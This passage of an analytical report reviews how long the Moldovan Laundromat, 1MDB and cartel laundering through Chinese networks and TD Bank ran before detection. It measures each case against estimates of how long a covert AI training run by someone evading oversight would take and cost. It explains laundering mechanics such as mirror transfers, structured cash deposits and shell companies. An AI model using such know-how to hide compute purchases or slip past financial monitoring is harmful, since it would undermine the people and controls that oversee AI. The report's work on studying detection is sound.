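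Very little came of that meeting. Anticoruptie.md's list of orders shows that two judges alone certified another $2.58 billion of debt after it. On 18 December 2012, the body that supervises Moldova's judges criticised a $30 million order by one of their colleagues and notified the prosecutor general. That day, one of the two judges, who had already handed in his resignation, signed a last order for $500 million.

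| Event | Date | Years after the first lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Valemont sues in Chișinău | 22 October 2010 | 0 |
| Press reports on single orders; prosecutors announce an investigation | February 2012 | 1.3 |
| Supreme Security Council discusses the flows | Mid-2012 | 1.7 |
| Financial intelligence unit takes up the case | December 2013 | 3.1 |
| Russian newspaper Kommersant describes the scheme | April 2014 | 3.5 |
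| OCCRP's first series | 22 August 2014 | 3.8 |
| Trasta loses its licence | 3 March 2016 | 5.4 |
| OCCRP's second series | 20 March 2017 | 6.4 |

The stop date is approximate. OCCRP reports that one shell company, Westburn Enterprises, was busy until spring 2014, and a diagram in the documents it published shows money passing through Moldindconbank from 24 February 2014 onward. If the main flow ended around April 2014, the run time is about 3.5 years and the response lag is a little over two years.

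The lag would be longer if the bank gave an earlier warning. A former governor of the central bank said that Moldindconbank had reported all of these transactions to the financial intelligence unit since 2010, yet the unit fined the bank about $250,000 for failing to report suspicious activity. The governor's claim and the fine are consistent if the bank reported the transfers as routine large payments without calling them suspicious. The unit would then have had the data from the start but no specific warning.

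Officials noticed the scheme fairly quickly. The first criminal investigation began about 16 months after the first lawsuit, well within the 740 days that Rahman gives as the longest worthwhile AI training run. But the launderers had to put their claims before dozens of judges, which someone secretly running computers would not have to do. Despite this exposure to the courts, the authorities let the money flow for another two years.

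### What stopped the money

Kommersant publicly exposed the scheme in April 2014, four months before OCCRP's series, in an article that put the total at $18.5 billion. The newspaper stories of 2012 don't count as exposure because they covered single debts. One headline presented three Russian billionaires and a large Russian company as the targets of Moldovan crooks. Criminals in the region used fake debts to seize companies, so reporters could easily have mistaken the court orders for an attack on the Russian firms, which were in fact paying willingly.

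Arrests explain the sharp drop in inflows better than press coverage does. The German Marshall Fund notes that the drop followed the coverage, but annual totals can't show whether the coverage caused it, and the main flow seems to have ended before OCCRP published anything. The head of the financial intelligence unit told reporters that his office had opened a case against one judicial executor in February 2014 and arrested another in March. The executors were the scheme's weak point, since nearly $17 billion had passed through the account of one of them. Investigators could probably have stopped most of the money by going after a handful of executors in 2012.

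Ion Sturza, a former prime minister, gave a rival explanation in a television interview. He said the system collapsed because the Moldovans involved had demanded a bigger share. Veaceslav Platon, the businessman who controlled Moldindconbank according to the German Marshall Fund, left Moldova on 14 February 2014, so the dates fit this account too.

### What the journalists added

The 2014 series relied on official work. OCCRP's *The $20 Billion Bank in the Country of the Poor* (2014) cites law enforcement reports that the reporters had obtained. They added bank statements and company records, and knocked on doors. They found that guarantors of enormous debts drove delivery vans or sold pork, and they questioned one of the judges in a car park. This reporting made it much harder to believe that the debts were real, but the reporters still did not know who was putting money into the scheme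 or taking it out.

According to OCCRP's *About the Project* (2017), an anonymous source leaked two sets of bank records to OCCRP and the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta, one from Moldindconbank and one from Trasta. Data analysts combined them into a database of 75,000 transfers, which reporters from 32 countries searched. The reporters compared the names with sanctions lists, company registers and the Panama Papers, an earlier leak from a law firm that sold offshore companies. They often recognised names that colleagues in other countries did not.

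The journalists found that many of the heaviest users of the Laundromat were businessmen who had grown rich from Russian state contracts. One man's companies received at least $277 million. In 2012 and 2013, firms controlled by his family and its partners won contracts worth nearly $3.7 billion from the state railway.

*The World's Laundromats* (Radu, 2017), by OCCRP's director, explains that law enforcement agencies had gathered these records, which reached reporters mainly because the agencies could not get Russia's full cooperation. The source therefore probably worked in or near one of those agencies. Radu also calls teams of reporters the only global enemies of organised crime, which is hard to square with law enforcement having gathered his data. The reporters' real advantage was that they could work faster across borders. A prosecutor who wants a foreign company's records has to send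 a formal request and wait, while a reporter can call a colleague.

*Mesures de lutte contre le blanchiment de capitaux* (2019), an evaluation by the Council of Europe's MONEYVAL, describes the Laundromat as a case that the Moldovan authorities identified. They did discover it, but without the two series the public would have known much less about where the money went.

### What the receiving banks did

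Radu argues that a few clicks in public databases would have shown the receiving banks that their wealthy corporate customers belonged, on paper, to poor people in Moldova, Ukraine or Russia. His point is supported by the case of Westburn, a Scottish company with £1 of share capital that had never reported a profit, yet took in more than $2.25 billion between March 2012 and spring 2014. Howard Wilkinson had spent £1 to find the same kind of mismatch at Danske.

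Some banks did react. Handelsbanken of Sweden told OCCRP that it had ended its relationship with Trasta in 2013, at least a few months before the flow stopped. HSBC, which had handled more than half a billion dollars from the scheme's companies, said the case showed that banks and governments needed to share more information. Most of the dozens of banks reporters contacted said only that they took laundering seriously. Most of the payments were in dollars, so they also passed through New York. The German Marshall Fund argues that the US government would have seen them if it had built the database of international payments that Congress authorised in 2004.

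Trasta dismissed the 2014 series as distorted facts and speculation. The European Central Bank withdrew Trasta's licence on 3 March 2016, and a court in Riga ordered the bank's liquidation eleven days later, according to Latvijas Banka's *Joint-Stock Company in Liquidation Trasta Komercbanka*. The regulator's reasons included long-running losses, too little capital, and serious and sustained breaches of the anti-laundering rules, according to LSM's *Financial regulator pulls license from Trasta Komercbanka*. The Laundromat may have hastened the bank's end, but the bank was in trouble anyway. Moldindconbank has always denied wrongdoing.

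### Why the cases stalled

Moldovan prosecutors were unusually dependent on Russia because, according to the German Marshall Fund, Moldovan law allowed a laundering investigation only if the money was proven to come from a crime. Any such crime would have happened in Russia, so in practice a Russian court had to rule first.

In September 2014 two Russian investigators came to Chișinău. Their passports had consecutive numbers and were one day old, so their hosts suspected they were secret agents. They stayed for two days and provided nothing useful. When the Moldovans called Moscow, officials there passed them from one department of the FSB to another. In March 2017 the Moldovan parliament complained that Russia was harassing Moldovan officials who tried to enter the country. OCCRP reported that FSB representatives had sat on the board of at least one of the Russian banks that sent the money,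 which may partly explain why Russia helped so little.

Russia pursued some suspects itself. The FSB arrested the banker Alexander Grigoriev in 2015 on suspicion of laundering $46 billion through Moldova and the Baltic states. Ziarul de Gardă's *The Russian Laundromat Case Was Sent to the Court* reports that Russian prosecutors also sent a Moscow court a case against five people over 126 billion roubles that went to Moldindconbank. The charge was using forged documents to transfer currency abroad, which prosecutors can prove without establishing where the money came from.

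Moldova's prosecutor general did not ask for permission to prosecute the judges until September 2016. By spring 2017, prosecutors had charged 16 judges, four executors, four central bank officials and nine employees of a commercial bank, according to UAWire's *Moldova discloses details of $22 billion money laundering case*. A court acquitted all four central bank officials in January 2023, ending a case that had lasted five and a half years, according to Albasat's *Former NBM vice governor acquitted in Laundromat case*.

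By June 2026 Moldova's Supreme Court had decided one Laundromat case. Moldpres' *Supreme Court of Justice delivered first verdict in Russian Laundromat cases* reports that the court found a former judge guilty over a $200 million order from May 2011, but did not punish him because the five-year time limit had expired. Counted from the order, the limit ran out in May 2016, four months before the prosecutor general asked to proceed. Lower courts have acquitted some of the other judges and found others guilty after the time limit for punishment had passed, and several cases are still pending.

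## Exposure by a leak and foreign prosecutors: 1MDB

Malaysia's investigators had much of their evidence at home, unlike Moldova's, who needed evidence from a foreign state that would not provide it. But Malaysia's prime minister had received some of the stolen money, and he could remove the people in charge of the inquiry.

1Malaysia Development Berhad, or 1MDB, was a development company owned by Malaysia's finance ministry. It began in February 2009 as an investment fund for the state of Terengganu and raised about $1.4 billion by selling notes. The finance ministry took it over that July. Najib Razak, the prime minister, controlled who sat on its board, and its larger commitments needed his approval. Jho Low, a Malaysian businessman, had helped set up the fund and had great influence over it but never held a post there.

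The fullest account of the money is the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem* (2020), filed in a lawsuit over an Andy Warhol portrait that prosecutors traced to the fund. Its claims are allegations, but they draw on bank records, emails and recorded phone calls. It refers to Najib only as "Malaysian Official 1".

### Four diversions

| Date | Pretext | Amount diverted | First stop |
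|---|---|---|---|
| September 2009 to October 2011 | Oil venture with PetroSaudi | $1.03 billion | Good Star, at RBS Coutts in Zurich |
| May and October 2012 | Payment for a guarantee of two bond issues | $1.37 billion | A false "Aabar", at BSI in Lugano |
| March 2013 | Joint venture with Abu Dhabi | $1.26 billion | Tanore, at Falcon Bank in Singapore |
| May to September 2014 | Buying back options from Aabar | $0.85 billion | The false "Aabar" and a second one, at UBS in Singapore |

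In September 2009, 1MDB's board agreed to put $1 billion into a joint venture with PetroSaudi, a private Saudi oil company. The board expected the whole sum to go to the venture's bank account. On 30 September, executives sent $300 million there and $700 million to Good Star, a Seychelles company whose only share Low had bought for $1. The contract described the $700 million as repayment of a loan from PetroSaudi to the venture, made five days earlier. But the venture did not open a bank account until the day the loan fell due. Good Star received another $330 million in four payments in 2011.

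1MDB then needed new money. In 2012 Goldman Sachs arranged two bond issues of $1.75 billion each, with a guarantee from IPIC, a state fund in Abu Dhabi. 1MDB sent $577 million of the proceeds to Aabar Investments PJS Limited the day after the first sale closed, and $790 million on the day of the second. IPIC had a real subsidiary called Aabar Investments PJS. Two of its top executives had set up the similarly named company that received the money, in the British Virgin Islands, so a banker who called the real Aabar to check might have reached one of the conspirators.

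Goldman's third bond issue, for $3 billion, closed on 19 March 2013. Over $1.2 billion of the proceeds soon reached Tanore, a shell company in the name of one of Low's associates. Tanore paid $620 million into Najib's account at AmBank in Malaysia on 21 March and another $61 million on 25 March, which together make up the widely reported $681 million. The same account had already received $20 million in 2011 and at least $30 million in 2012. Najib returned $620 million to Tanore that August, and $27.3 million of that money paid for a pink diamond necklace for his wife.

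In 2014 Deutsche Bank arranged two loans to 1MDB, for $250 million and $975 million, to buy back options that the fund had granted to Aabar. Most of the money went to the two false Aabars. Low received $142 million of the first loan within a week and spent almost all of it on a yacht.

### Different answers for different banks

BSI, a Swiss private bank, turned the joint venture away at the start. A PetroSaudi officer had told the bank that Low would receive part of the $1 billion as a commission for making introductions. "I don't like the transaction at all!" a banker in Lugano wrote on 28 September 2009. The organisers then went to J.P. Morgan's Swiss bank, did not give it the same details, and had an account two days later.

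Deutsche Bank in Malaysia had to send the $700 million, but the payment order contained only an account number. A 1MDB official told the bank that the money was for PetroSaudi and that 1MDB was omitting the name "to avoid any unforeseen circumstance". On a recorded call, a Deutsche supervisor admitted that compliance was "a little bit sticky". 1MDB's executive director replied that the compliance staff would be to blame if the deal fell through. The supervisor then called Malaysia's central bank, where an official said the payment was a matter for the government as long as it kept to its original purpose. Deutsche sent the money at 3.14 pm. Almost two hours later, a compliance officer asked for written confirmation of the recipient.

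RBS Coutts blocked the money until Deutsche supplied a name. 1MDB's chief executive told Deutsche that the account belonged to Good Star and that PetroSaudi owned Good Star, but Coutts had Low on file as the owner. Low gave Coutts a contract under which Good Star would invest the $700 million for 1MDB, and the bank released the money the same day. Its staff were still uneasy, so they met Low and 1MDB's executive director in Zurich on 28 October, and the director confirmed Low's story. A few months later, Low replaced the investment contract with a loan agreement. He said the 2011 payments were for assets he was selling to 1MDB, including a New York hotel that he didn't own.

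Deutsche therefore thought 1MDB was paying PetroSaudi, Coutts thought 1MDB was investing with Low, and the central bank thought 1MDB was buying shares in the joint venture. Each institution had heard only one of these contradictory accounts. As at Danske, the banks mostly raised their doubts with the people they doubted. Deutsche and Coutts might have found the contradiction if they had discussed the purpose of the payment, although bank secrecy would have limited what Coutts could say.

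The first warning came at a meeting of 1MDB's directors on 3 October 2009, three days after the first diversion. The directors learned that $700 million had bypassed the venture's account, complained that nobody had consulted them, and asked whether 1MDB could get the money back. A week later the chief executive repeated that it had gone directly to PetroSaudi to repay the loan. The directors never heard the name Good Star and didn't know that anyone had stolen the money. But they knew which payment was wrong and how large it was, and they had authority over the people who had made it.

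### The auditors and the drillships

1MDB eventually had to account for the missing billion. It exchanged its stake in the joint venture for debt, then for shares in a PetroSaudi subsidiary whose main assets were two drillships, and finally for units in a Cayman Islands fund that held only those shares. 1MDB valued the fund units at $2.318 billion, although the subsidiary had net assets of $94 million.

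BSI helped with this, three years after it had refused the original deal. One reason may be that a Singapore banker who had worked at RBS Coutts in 2009 later managed a 1MDB account at BSI. That banker's office was the registered place for Good Star's records. In 2012 another BSI banker warned that a market valuation would be "risky" because it would need too much "engineering". BSI instead relied on what 1MDB claimed to have paid.

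KPMG, 1MDB's auditor, met fund officials and BSI bankers on 12 December 2012. The officials and bankers did not mention the drillships and gave the impression that cash backed the units. KPMG signed the accounts two weeks later. It kept asking what the fund owned and how it had been valued, and resigned in early 2014 because it did not have enough information. Deloitte took over, and 1MDB's subsidiary reported the same $2.318 billion that March.

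That autumn 1MDB claimed to have redeemed more than $1.2 billion of the units in cash. The cash was money from the Deutsche loans that the conspirators sent through the fund several times. Deutsche had accepted the almost worthless units as security for the larger loan, so the conspirators were using the bank's own money to make its security look sound.

### Goldman Sachs and Falcon Bank

Goldman's compliance staff had decided early on to keep away from Low. According to the bank's 2020 settlement with the US Department of Justice, two of its bankers, Tim Leissner and Roger Ng, tried several times to make him a client, but compliance staff could not establish where his wealth came from. In March 2010 a regional head of compliance wanted to "shut this down once and for all", and a year later a senior colleague called Low "a name to be avoided".

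Leissner and Ng went on working with him in secret. In February 2012 Low told them in London that officials in Abu Dhabi and Malaysia would need bribes before they approved the first bond. Goldman's control staff suspected that Low was involved in all three bond issues and repeatedly asked the deal team about him. Leissner admitted only that Low had arranged one meeting in Abu Dhabi. The bank had searched its bankers' emails on other deals, but it did not search Leissner's, where it would have found several messages linking Low to the bond. It also failed to check what 1MDB had done with the first bond's proceeds before selling the second, five months later.

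Goldman booked about $582 million in fees for the three bond issues, or 9 per cent of the $6.5 billion raised, far more than borrowers with a state guarantee usually pay. The profits may have made the bank less curious, as they had at Danske, but some executives were plainly indifferent. When a Goldman partner told a senior executive on a recorded line in May 2013 that an Abu Dhabi official wanted something "in his pocket", the executive asked what was disturbing about that.

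Falcon Bank in Singapore handled the $681 million. The bank was told by email that the receiving account belonged to SRC International, a Malaysian state company. On 25 March 2013 Falcon's chief executive called the paperwork for the Tanore transfers "absolutely ridiculous" and demanded better documents within six hours. Falcon processed the transfers anyway, partly because its chairman, Mohamed Al-Husseiny, vouched for them. Al-Husseiny was also chief executive of the real Aabar and a director of the false one.

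Eight months later, Falcon's compliance department questioned how much art Tanore was buying, and as a result Tanore could not pay for a $5.5 million Van Gogh drawing. The bank had let the earlier $681 million payment through, probably because the chairman had intervened.

The Justice Department's account of these exchanges mentions no suspicious activity reports. Banks may have filed some in confidence, but there is no public sign that one led the authorities to the scheme. Falcon's chief executive warned Low of "a huge problem" if another bank objected and "this gets reported". Goldman apparently did not bring the case to prosecutors either, since its Malaysian subsidiary's plea agreement with the US Department of Justice gives neither company credit for voluntary disclosure.

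### Justo's files and the press

Journalists were questioning the fund's debts before the first diversion. In March 2009 Low sent a Goldman employee an outline of press questions about a fund that would run entirely on borrowed money. Opposition politicians and The Edge, a Malaysian business newspaper, later pressed 1MDB about its growing debts and late accounts. Malaysian blogs correctly linked Low to 1MDB, but no outsider could prove the link. When a Goldman executive asked in April 2013 about rumours of an intermediary, Leissner replied that the blogs "always try to link" Low to the fund.

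Xavier Justo, a Swiss former employee of PetroSaudi, supplied the proof. He had left the company in 2011 after a dispute over money and kept copies of many of its emails and documents. In early 2015 he gave the files to The Edge and to Clare Rewcastle Brown, a British journalist who ran the website Sarawak Report. He wanted $2 million for them, which The Edge agreed to pay but never did. On 28 February 2015 Sarawak Report described how $700 million had gone to Good Star, a company it linked to Low.

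Justo's motives were less noble than Howard Wilkinson's at Danske, and he took a greater risk. Thai police arrested him in June 2015, and a court sentenced him to three years in prison for trying to blackmail PetroSaudi. He was more effective in one respect, because he went to reporters and the company could not suppress his evidence in an internal review. But he had left PetroSaudi in 2011, so his files could not show what happened to the later Goldman bonds.

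The publication prompted at least one bank to act. In March 2015 BSI asked Low about Good Star, which had sent about $389 million to one of his accounts there. He produced a letter from PetroSaudi's chief executive claiming that PetroSaudi had owned Good Star since 2009, although Low had told BSI many times before 2015 that he or his family owned it. A month later he produced another letter, in which a Saudi associate claimed to have funded the payments himself and insisted that they "should not in any event be construed as an act of corruption". An associate of Low's had used the same words in 2013, in letters giving Low paintings that Tanore had bought, which suggests that one person drafted all of these letters.

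### The inquiry at home

On 2 July 2015 the Wall Street Journal reported that Malaysian investigators had traced nearly $700 million to accounts they believed to be Najib's. The newspaper's documents came from the government's own inquiry, so in this part of the case Malaysian officials had found the money before journalists reported it. A task force from the central bank, the police, the anti-corruption commission and the attorney general's office was investigating, and it froze six bank accounts within days of the article.

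On 28 July Najib replaced the attorney general and dismissed his own deputy, who had criticised the handling of 1MDB. The government had just suspended The Edge's two newspapers for three months. In January 2016 the new attorney general confirmed that the $681 million had reached Najib's account, but called it a personal donation from the Saudi royal family. BenarNews' *Malaysia* notes that he cleared Najib of wrongdoing.

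The inquiry therefore ended when it had the most evidence. A domestic authority can find a scheme and still be unable to act if the suspect can appoint and dismiss the authority's leaders.

### Prosecutors abroad

The stolen money had passed through countries where Najib had no such power. Singapore's police froze two bank accounts in mid-July 2015. Swiss prosecutors opened a criminal case in August and had frozen tens of millions of dollars by early September. Both countries were investigating banks they had licensed, so these were foreign investigations only from Malaysia's point of view. In 2016 Singapore's central bank ordered two of the banks to close their business there, BSI in May and Falcon in October.

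The United States had a weaker connection to the crime, but nearly all the transfers were in dollars. J.P. Morgan's New York business processed the original $700 million as a correspondent bank, and J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo processed the payments to Najib. The banks did not stop the money, but their records let prosecutors trace it years later without Malaysia's help. The transfers also gave American courts jurisdiction, as did the houses, hotels and film rights that Low and his friends bought in the United States.

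On 20 July 2016 American prosecutors filed civil forfeiture suits, which are brought against property rather than a person. Prosecutors must show that the property came from a crime, but they do not need to arrest or convict anyone. This suited the 1MDB case because Low was out of reach and the prime minister was in office. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seeks to Recover More Than $1 Billion Obtained from Corruption* describes the suits as the largest single action under its programme against foreign kleptocrats. The department put the number of complaints at 16 and the amount stolen at more than $3.5 billion, a figure it later raised to $4.5 billion. Zagaris (2016), in *U.S. and Singapore Bring Forfeiture Actions in 1MDB Scandal*, records that Singapore announced a forfeiture action and criminal investigations on 21 July.

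Prosecutors had proof that journalists could not obtain. They had the account files with the owners' signatures, and they could show that all the money in Tanore's account when it paid Najib had come from 1MDB, which contradicted the story that the payment was a Saudi donation. By July 2020 the United States had sought more than $2.1 billion in assets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Seeks to Recover More Than $300 Million in Additional Assets*.

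The prosecutors probably would not have started when they did without the press. Banks in Zurich, Singapore and New York had held the records for up to six years, and the foreign cases became public only after Sarawak Report and the Wall Street Journal published their stories.

### How long it took

| Event | Date | Years after the first diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Directors ask about recovering the $700 million | 3 October 2009 | 0.0 |
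| KPMG resigns | Early 2014 | About 4.3 |
| Last large diversion | About September 2014 | 5.0 |
| Sarawak Report publishes | 28 February 2015 | 5.4 |
| Wall Street Journal reports on Najib's accounts | 2 July 2015 | 5.8 |
| First known freezing of accounts | July 2015 | 5.8 |
| US civil suits | 20 July 2016 | 6.8 |

The run time was about five years, and the response lag was almost the same because the directors gave their warning so early. According to the 2016 suits, the thefts ran from 2009 to 2015, which would make both periods somewhat longer. Public exposure came after 5.4 years and the first freeze after 5.8.

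The main flow of stolen money ended months before Sarawak Report published, so no outsider seems to have stopped it. By 2014 the conspirators were using new loans to hide old thefts, and they may have been running out of lenders. 1MDB was planning to sell shares in its power companies to repay Deutsche Bank, so the publicity may have prevented another round of theft.

The first transfer would have covered the $441 million that Rahman estimates for an evader's AI hardware, with about $250 million left over. He estimates that the longest worthwhile training run would last 740 days. 740 days into the scheme, Good Star had received $905 million, and the scheme continued for three more years. This is evidence against his view that private purchases of that size are easily detectable, but it is not conclusive, because 1MDB was a state fund and bankers accepted explanations from it that they might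 have rejected from an unknown company.

### Verdicts and settlements

Goldman settled in October 2020, admitting its part in a conspiracy that paid or promised about $1.6 billion in bribes. Its Malaysian subsidiary pleaded guilty. The Stanford FCPA Clearinghouse puts the American settlement at over $2.9 billion, including the return of about $606 million in fees. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *AGC, CAD and MAS take action against Goldman Sachs (Singapore) Pte* (2020) announced parallel measures the next day. Ng received ten years in prison in 2023. Leissner, who had pleaded guilty and testified against him, received two years in May 2025. A Swiss court convicted two PetroSaudi executives in 2024.

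Asset recovery has continued. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint for Forfeiture in Rem*, filed in January 2025, seeks $20 million in cash and securities from a businessman who had unknowingly received stolen money through a consulting contract and a joint venture with 1MDB. In August 2025, J.P. Morgan agreed to pay Malaysia $330 million to settle the country's claims over 1MDB.

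Malaysia could prosecute Najib only after he lost the May 2018 election. He went to prison in August 2022 over money from SRC International. On 26 December 2025 the High Court in Kuala Lumpur convicted him of abuse of power and money laundering in the main 1MDB case, rejecting his claim that the money was a Saudi donation. It sentenced him to another 15 years in prison and fined him about $2.8 billion. His lawyers said he would appeal. The verdict came more than 12 years after the $681 million reached his account, and Low was still at large.

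## Exposure by police and bank reports: Chinese networks that launder for cartels

Najib could stop the Malaysian inquiry by dismissing the people running it. The brokers who launder money for Mexican drug cartels in the United States have no such protection. They also carry bags of cash into banks, which must report large cash deposits. They should be easier to catch than the launderers in the other three cases.

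### How the exchange works

A cartel that sells drugs in Los Angeles collects dollars in cash there but wants to spend the money in Mexico. Many wealthy people in China want dollars in the United States, but Chinese law lets each of them send only $50,000 abroad a year. *Federal Indictment Alleges Alliance Between Sinaloa Cartel and Money Launderers* (2024), a press release from the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), explains how a broker can serve both groups.

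An invented example shows the steps. Suppose a dollar costs 7 renminbi and the broker charges the cartel 1.5 per cent.

1. A courier hands the broker $1 million in cash in Los Angeles. The broker now owes the cartel $985,000 in Mexico.
2. A customer in Shanghai pays 7 million renminbi into a Chinese bank account that the broker has named. Once the money arrives, the broker gives $1 million to the customer's daughter in California.
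3. The broker uses 6.895 million of the renminbi to pay a Chinese factory for phones that a Mexican importer has ordered.
4. The importer pays the cartel $985,000 in pesos for the phones.

The broker keeps 105,000 renminbi, or $15,000. If the customer in Shanghai is desperate enough to pay 7.2 renminbi per dollar, the broker makes almost $29,000 more. The DEA reports that these brokers charge cartels far less than their competitors do. They can probably do this because they also make money from the customer.

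The dollars stay in the United States, the renminbi in China, and the pesos in Mexico. Only the phones cross a border, and their invoice is genuine. American investigators call such deals "mirror transfers". FinCEN's August 2025 study, *Chinese Money Laundering Networks*, notes that the parties to one half of a deal often don't know about the parties to the other. The customer in Shanghai may believe that he is only evading Chinese currency rules.

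The networks are most vulnerable to exposure when they handle cash. A broker can hand cash directly to a customer, but a customer who wants to buy a house will usually need the money in a bank. American banks must file a currency transaction report on any cash transaction above $10,000 that names the person who made it. Brokers therefore split deposits into smaller sums, buy luxury goods and ship them to China, or deposit the cash across many people's accounts. Some Chinese students in the United States appear to lend their accounts for a fee.

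### What the $312 billion measures

FinCEN found 137,153 reports of suspicious activity linked to these networks, filed between 2020 and 2024 and covering about $312 billion. It searched for reports that contained certain keywords and involved people with Chinese passports, then removed false positives by computer and by hand. Because FinCEN selected people by passport, the study cannot show how much cartel money Chinese networks launder compared with other launderers. It also misses helpers who hold other passports, unless the same report names someone with a Chinese one.

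The $312 billion is the sum of the activity that banks reported, not an estimate of the money laundered. FinCEN warns that the reports can include legal payments and attempted payments, and can count the same money both entering and leaving an account. Suppose a student receives $100,000 and sends it to a friend's account at another bank. The student's bank reports $200,000 of activity, the friend's bank reports $100,000, and a year later the student's bank files an update that repeats its first figure. The reports now add up to $500,000 for the same $100,000. But the total leaves out everything that banks failed to notice.

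A few very large reports also dominate the total. The average report covered about $2.3 million, but the median was about $86,000. Cash deposits, the transactions that most resemble drug money entering a bank, appeared in about a third of the reports. Those reports covered just over $33 billion, roughly a tenth of the total, and some of that cash may have had nothing to do with drugs.

The figures are stronger evidence that banks notice this activity than that their reports expose it. Some banks filed only after learning that a customer had been arrested or charged. Banks reported other customers repeatedly for years. Twelve institutions filed 34 reports on one person between 2015 and 2024, covering more than $81 million. Fifteen of the reports listed the person as a student, at four different Californian colleges. FinCEN doesn't reveal whether anyone investigated, but the reports evidently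 did not keep this person out of the financial system.

One bank or other firm described a much larger operation, in which electronics companies and thousands of Chinese nationals bought phones, other electronics and gift cards in bulk. They made more than seven million credit card purchases worth over $6 billion between 2019 and 2024. The average purchase was about $860, so each one would have looked ordinary on its own.

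Effort also varied between banks. Three of the 489 banks and credit unions in the study each filed more than 10,000 reports, and together they filed over a fifth of the total. Large banks naturally file more, but a launderer who can choose between hundreds of banks has good reason to look for a careless one.

### Reports on seven-year-old payments

Along with the study, FinCEN published an advisory that described the networks' methods and asked banks to put a particular code in any report about them. According to FinCEN's *Treasury Convenes Financial Institutions and Law Enforcement*, banks and other firms have since filed over 500 reports with the code, covering about $7.1 billion in transactions between December 2018 and November 2025.

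The oldest of these transactions was therefore at least six years and eight months old when it appeared in one of the new reports. That delay may not be typical, because FinCEN gave only the earliest and latest dates. A bank may also have reported the same customer before and then filed again with the new code. But the reports averaged about $14 million, six times the average in the earlier study, which suggests some banks had gone back through years of payments by groups of customers.

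Under American law, a bank generally has 30 days to report a suspicious payment, counted from when it first detects the suspicious facts rather than from the payment date. A bank that ignores a customer for six years and examines the account only after reading FinCEN's advisory may therefore still file on time. Such a report can help prosecutors build a case, but it comes far too late to stop the payment.

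The 500 reports are also few compared with the earlier study's count of about 2,300 relevant reports a month from banks and other firms. Many firms probably kept reporting without using the code, so the new count cannot show whether reporting rose or fell after the advisory.

### Da Ying Sze and TD Bank

Da Ying Sze, who owned a garment company in Queens, New York, laundered more than $653 million in cash from drug sales and other crimes between 2016 and 2021. He admitted this in February 2022, according to the IRS's *Queens man admits orchestrating $653 million money laundering conspiracy* (2022). He charged a fee of about 1 to 2 per cent, so he would have earned between $6.5 million and $13 million. He sent the money to thousands of people and companies in the United States, China, Hong Kong and elsewhere. The charges against him concern drug money but do not mention a cartel.

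Sze moved nearly three quarters of the money, about $474 million, through the American business of the Canadian bank TD. He had tried many banks and found TD by far the most permissive, according to the facts TD admitted in its plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. He used accounts in the names of shell companies and other people, sometimes deposited millions of dollars in cash in a day, and immediately moved the money out by wire transfer or official bank cheque. On 21 July 2020 he carried out a $372,000 cash transaction at a branch in midtown Manhattan while the account's supposed owner sat in the background. He carried out another, for $290,000, at a different branch that day.

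TD's monitoring system should have detected the laundering, but in 2011 the bank had switched off an automatic alarm for large cash transactions by businesses, and it left the alarm off until late 2022. The alarm would have gone off another 271 times for the business accounts that Sze's network controlled. TD had planned to adjust it and switch it back on, but managers kept postponing such work to save money. The bank spent less on its American anti-laundering programme in 2021 than in 2018, while its profits rose by about 26 per cent. Unlike Danske, whose managers had profitable customers to protect, TD gained mainly by saving money on checks.

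On 5 January 2020 a branch employee told the bank's anti-laundering staff that a customer might belong to a group that was depositing huge amounts of cash and possibly laundering it. In February an internal report listed $8.5 million in official cheques that two of the network's companies had bought, nearly all with cash. The executive who received the report was its only recipient, but she didn't read it carefully because she assumed that colleagues were getting it too.

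In July 2020 an employee who handled branch warnings called the network "a thorn in our side for quite some time". The employees handling these warnings were short-staffed and had a backlog, so in August a manager let them tell branches to stop sending warnings about customers already under review, unless the customers' behaviour changed or continued for more than 60 days. Several branch employees concluded that the bank had accepted Sze's activity. Late that year a branch manager begged his regional managers to act because his tellers no longer felt comfortable handling the cash. In February 2021 an employee asked how buying over $1 million in cheques with cash in one day was not money laundering, and a colleague replied, "oh it 100% is".

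### Reports that hid the launderer

TD filed reports on the network, but many made Sze harder to find. Branch staff often named the account holder on currency transaction reports instead of the man at the counter, and the bank's form made this easier by filling in the account holder's details automatically. The bank filed 564 such reports between June 2019 and February 2021, covering about $413 million.

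The suspicious activity reports were little better. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) states that TD eventually reported over 70 per cent of the network's transactions, many of them late. Only six reports listed Sze as a subject, and those covered less than 10 per cent of what he had laundered through the bank. TD did not correct its reports for almost two years after the police told it that Sze had carried out the transactions. The bank has neither admitted nor denied the parts of this account that go beyond its plea agreement.

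Sze also gave employees gift cards worth at least $57,000 in total, or about one dollar for every $8,300 he moved through TD. One recipient was Wilfredo Aquino, an assistant manager at a New York branch, who processed about 1,680 official cheques worth more than $92 million. *Two TD Bank Insiders Sentenced for Facilitating Money Laundering, Fraud*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey, reports that Aquino knew TD had closed other accounts linked to Sze. A colleague had also warned him that the activity "looks like money laundering". A court sentenced him to 46 months in prison in July 2026.

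Closing accounts could not stop Sze while employees let him use accounts in other people's names. TD was also slow to close accounts, taking nearly four months on average after deciding to do so. Accounts belonging to Sze's network and another laundering group moved about $168 million after the bank had decided to close them.

| Event | Date | Years after the start |
|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy begins, according to the charges | January 2016 | 0 |
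| Earliest dated warning by a TD employee | 5 January 2020 | 4.0 |
| Bank lets analysts tell branches to stop sending warnings | August 2020 | 4.6 |
| Network's last known month at TD | February 2021 | 5.1 |
| Agents seize $3.6 million in cash in Queens | 7 May 2021 | 5.3 |
| Sze pleads guilty | February 2022 | 6.1 |
| TD pleads guilty | October 2024 | 8.8 |
| Aquino's sentence | July 2026 | 10.5 |

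The start and seizure dates come from *United States of America v. Da Ying Sze*, in which the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of New Jersey set out the charges Sze pleaded guilty to. If the scheme stopped at the seizure, it ran for about 5.3 years, and the response lag was at least 488 days. The lag may have been longer, because TD had linked Sze to suspicious activity earlier, on a date FinCEN doesn't give. The four years before the first dated warning were almost long enough for two of Rahman's 740-day training runs.

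### How the agents found him

Federal agents built the case against Sze through physical surveillance. They had been watching him for months by spring 2021, according to Bloomberg Law's *The Criminal Money Laundering Scams That Cost TD Bank Billions* (2025). A news report republished by CapEdge describes DEA and IRS agents following suspects who carried large bags of cash into bank after bank in Flushing, Queens. Prosecutors unsealed a complaint against Sze in 2021, which probably made the scheme public.

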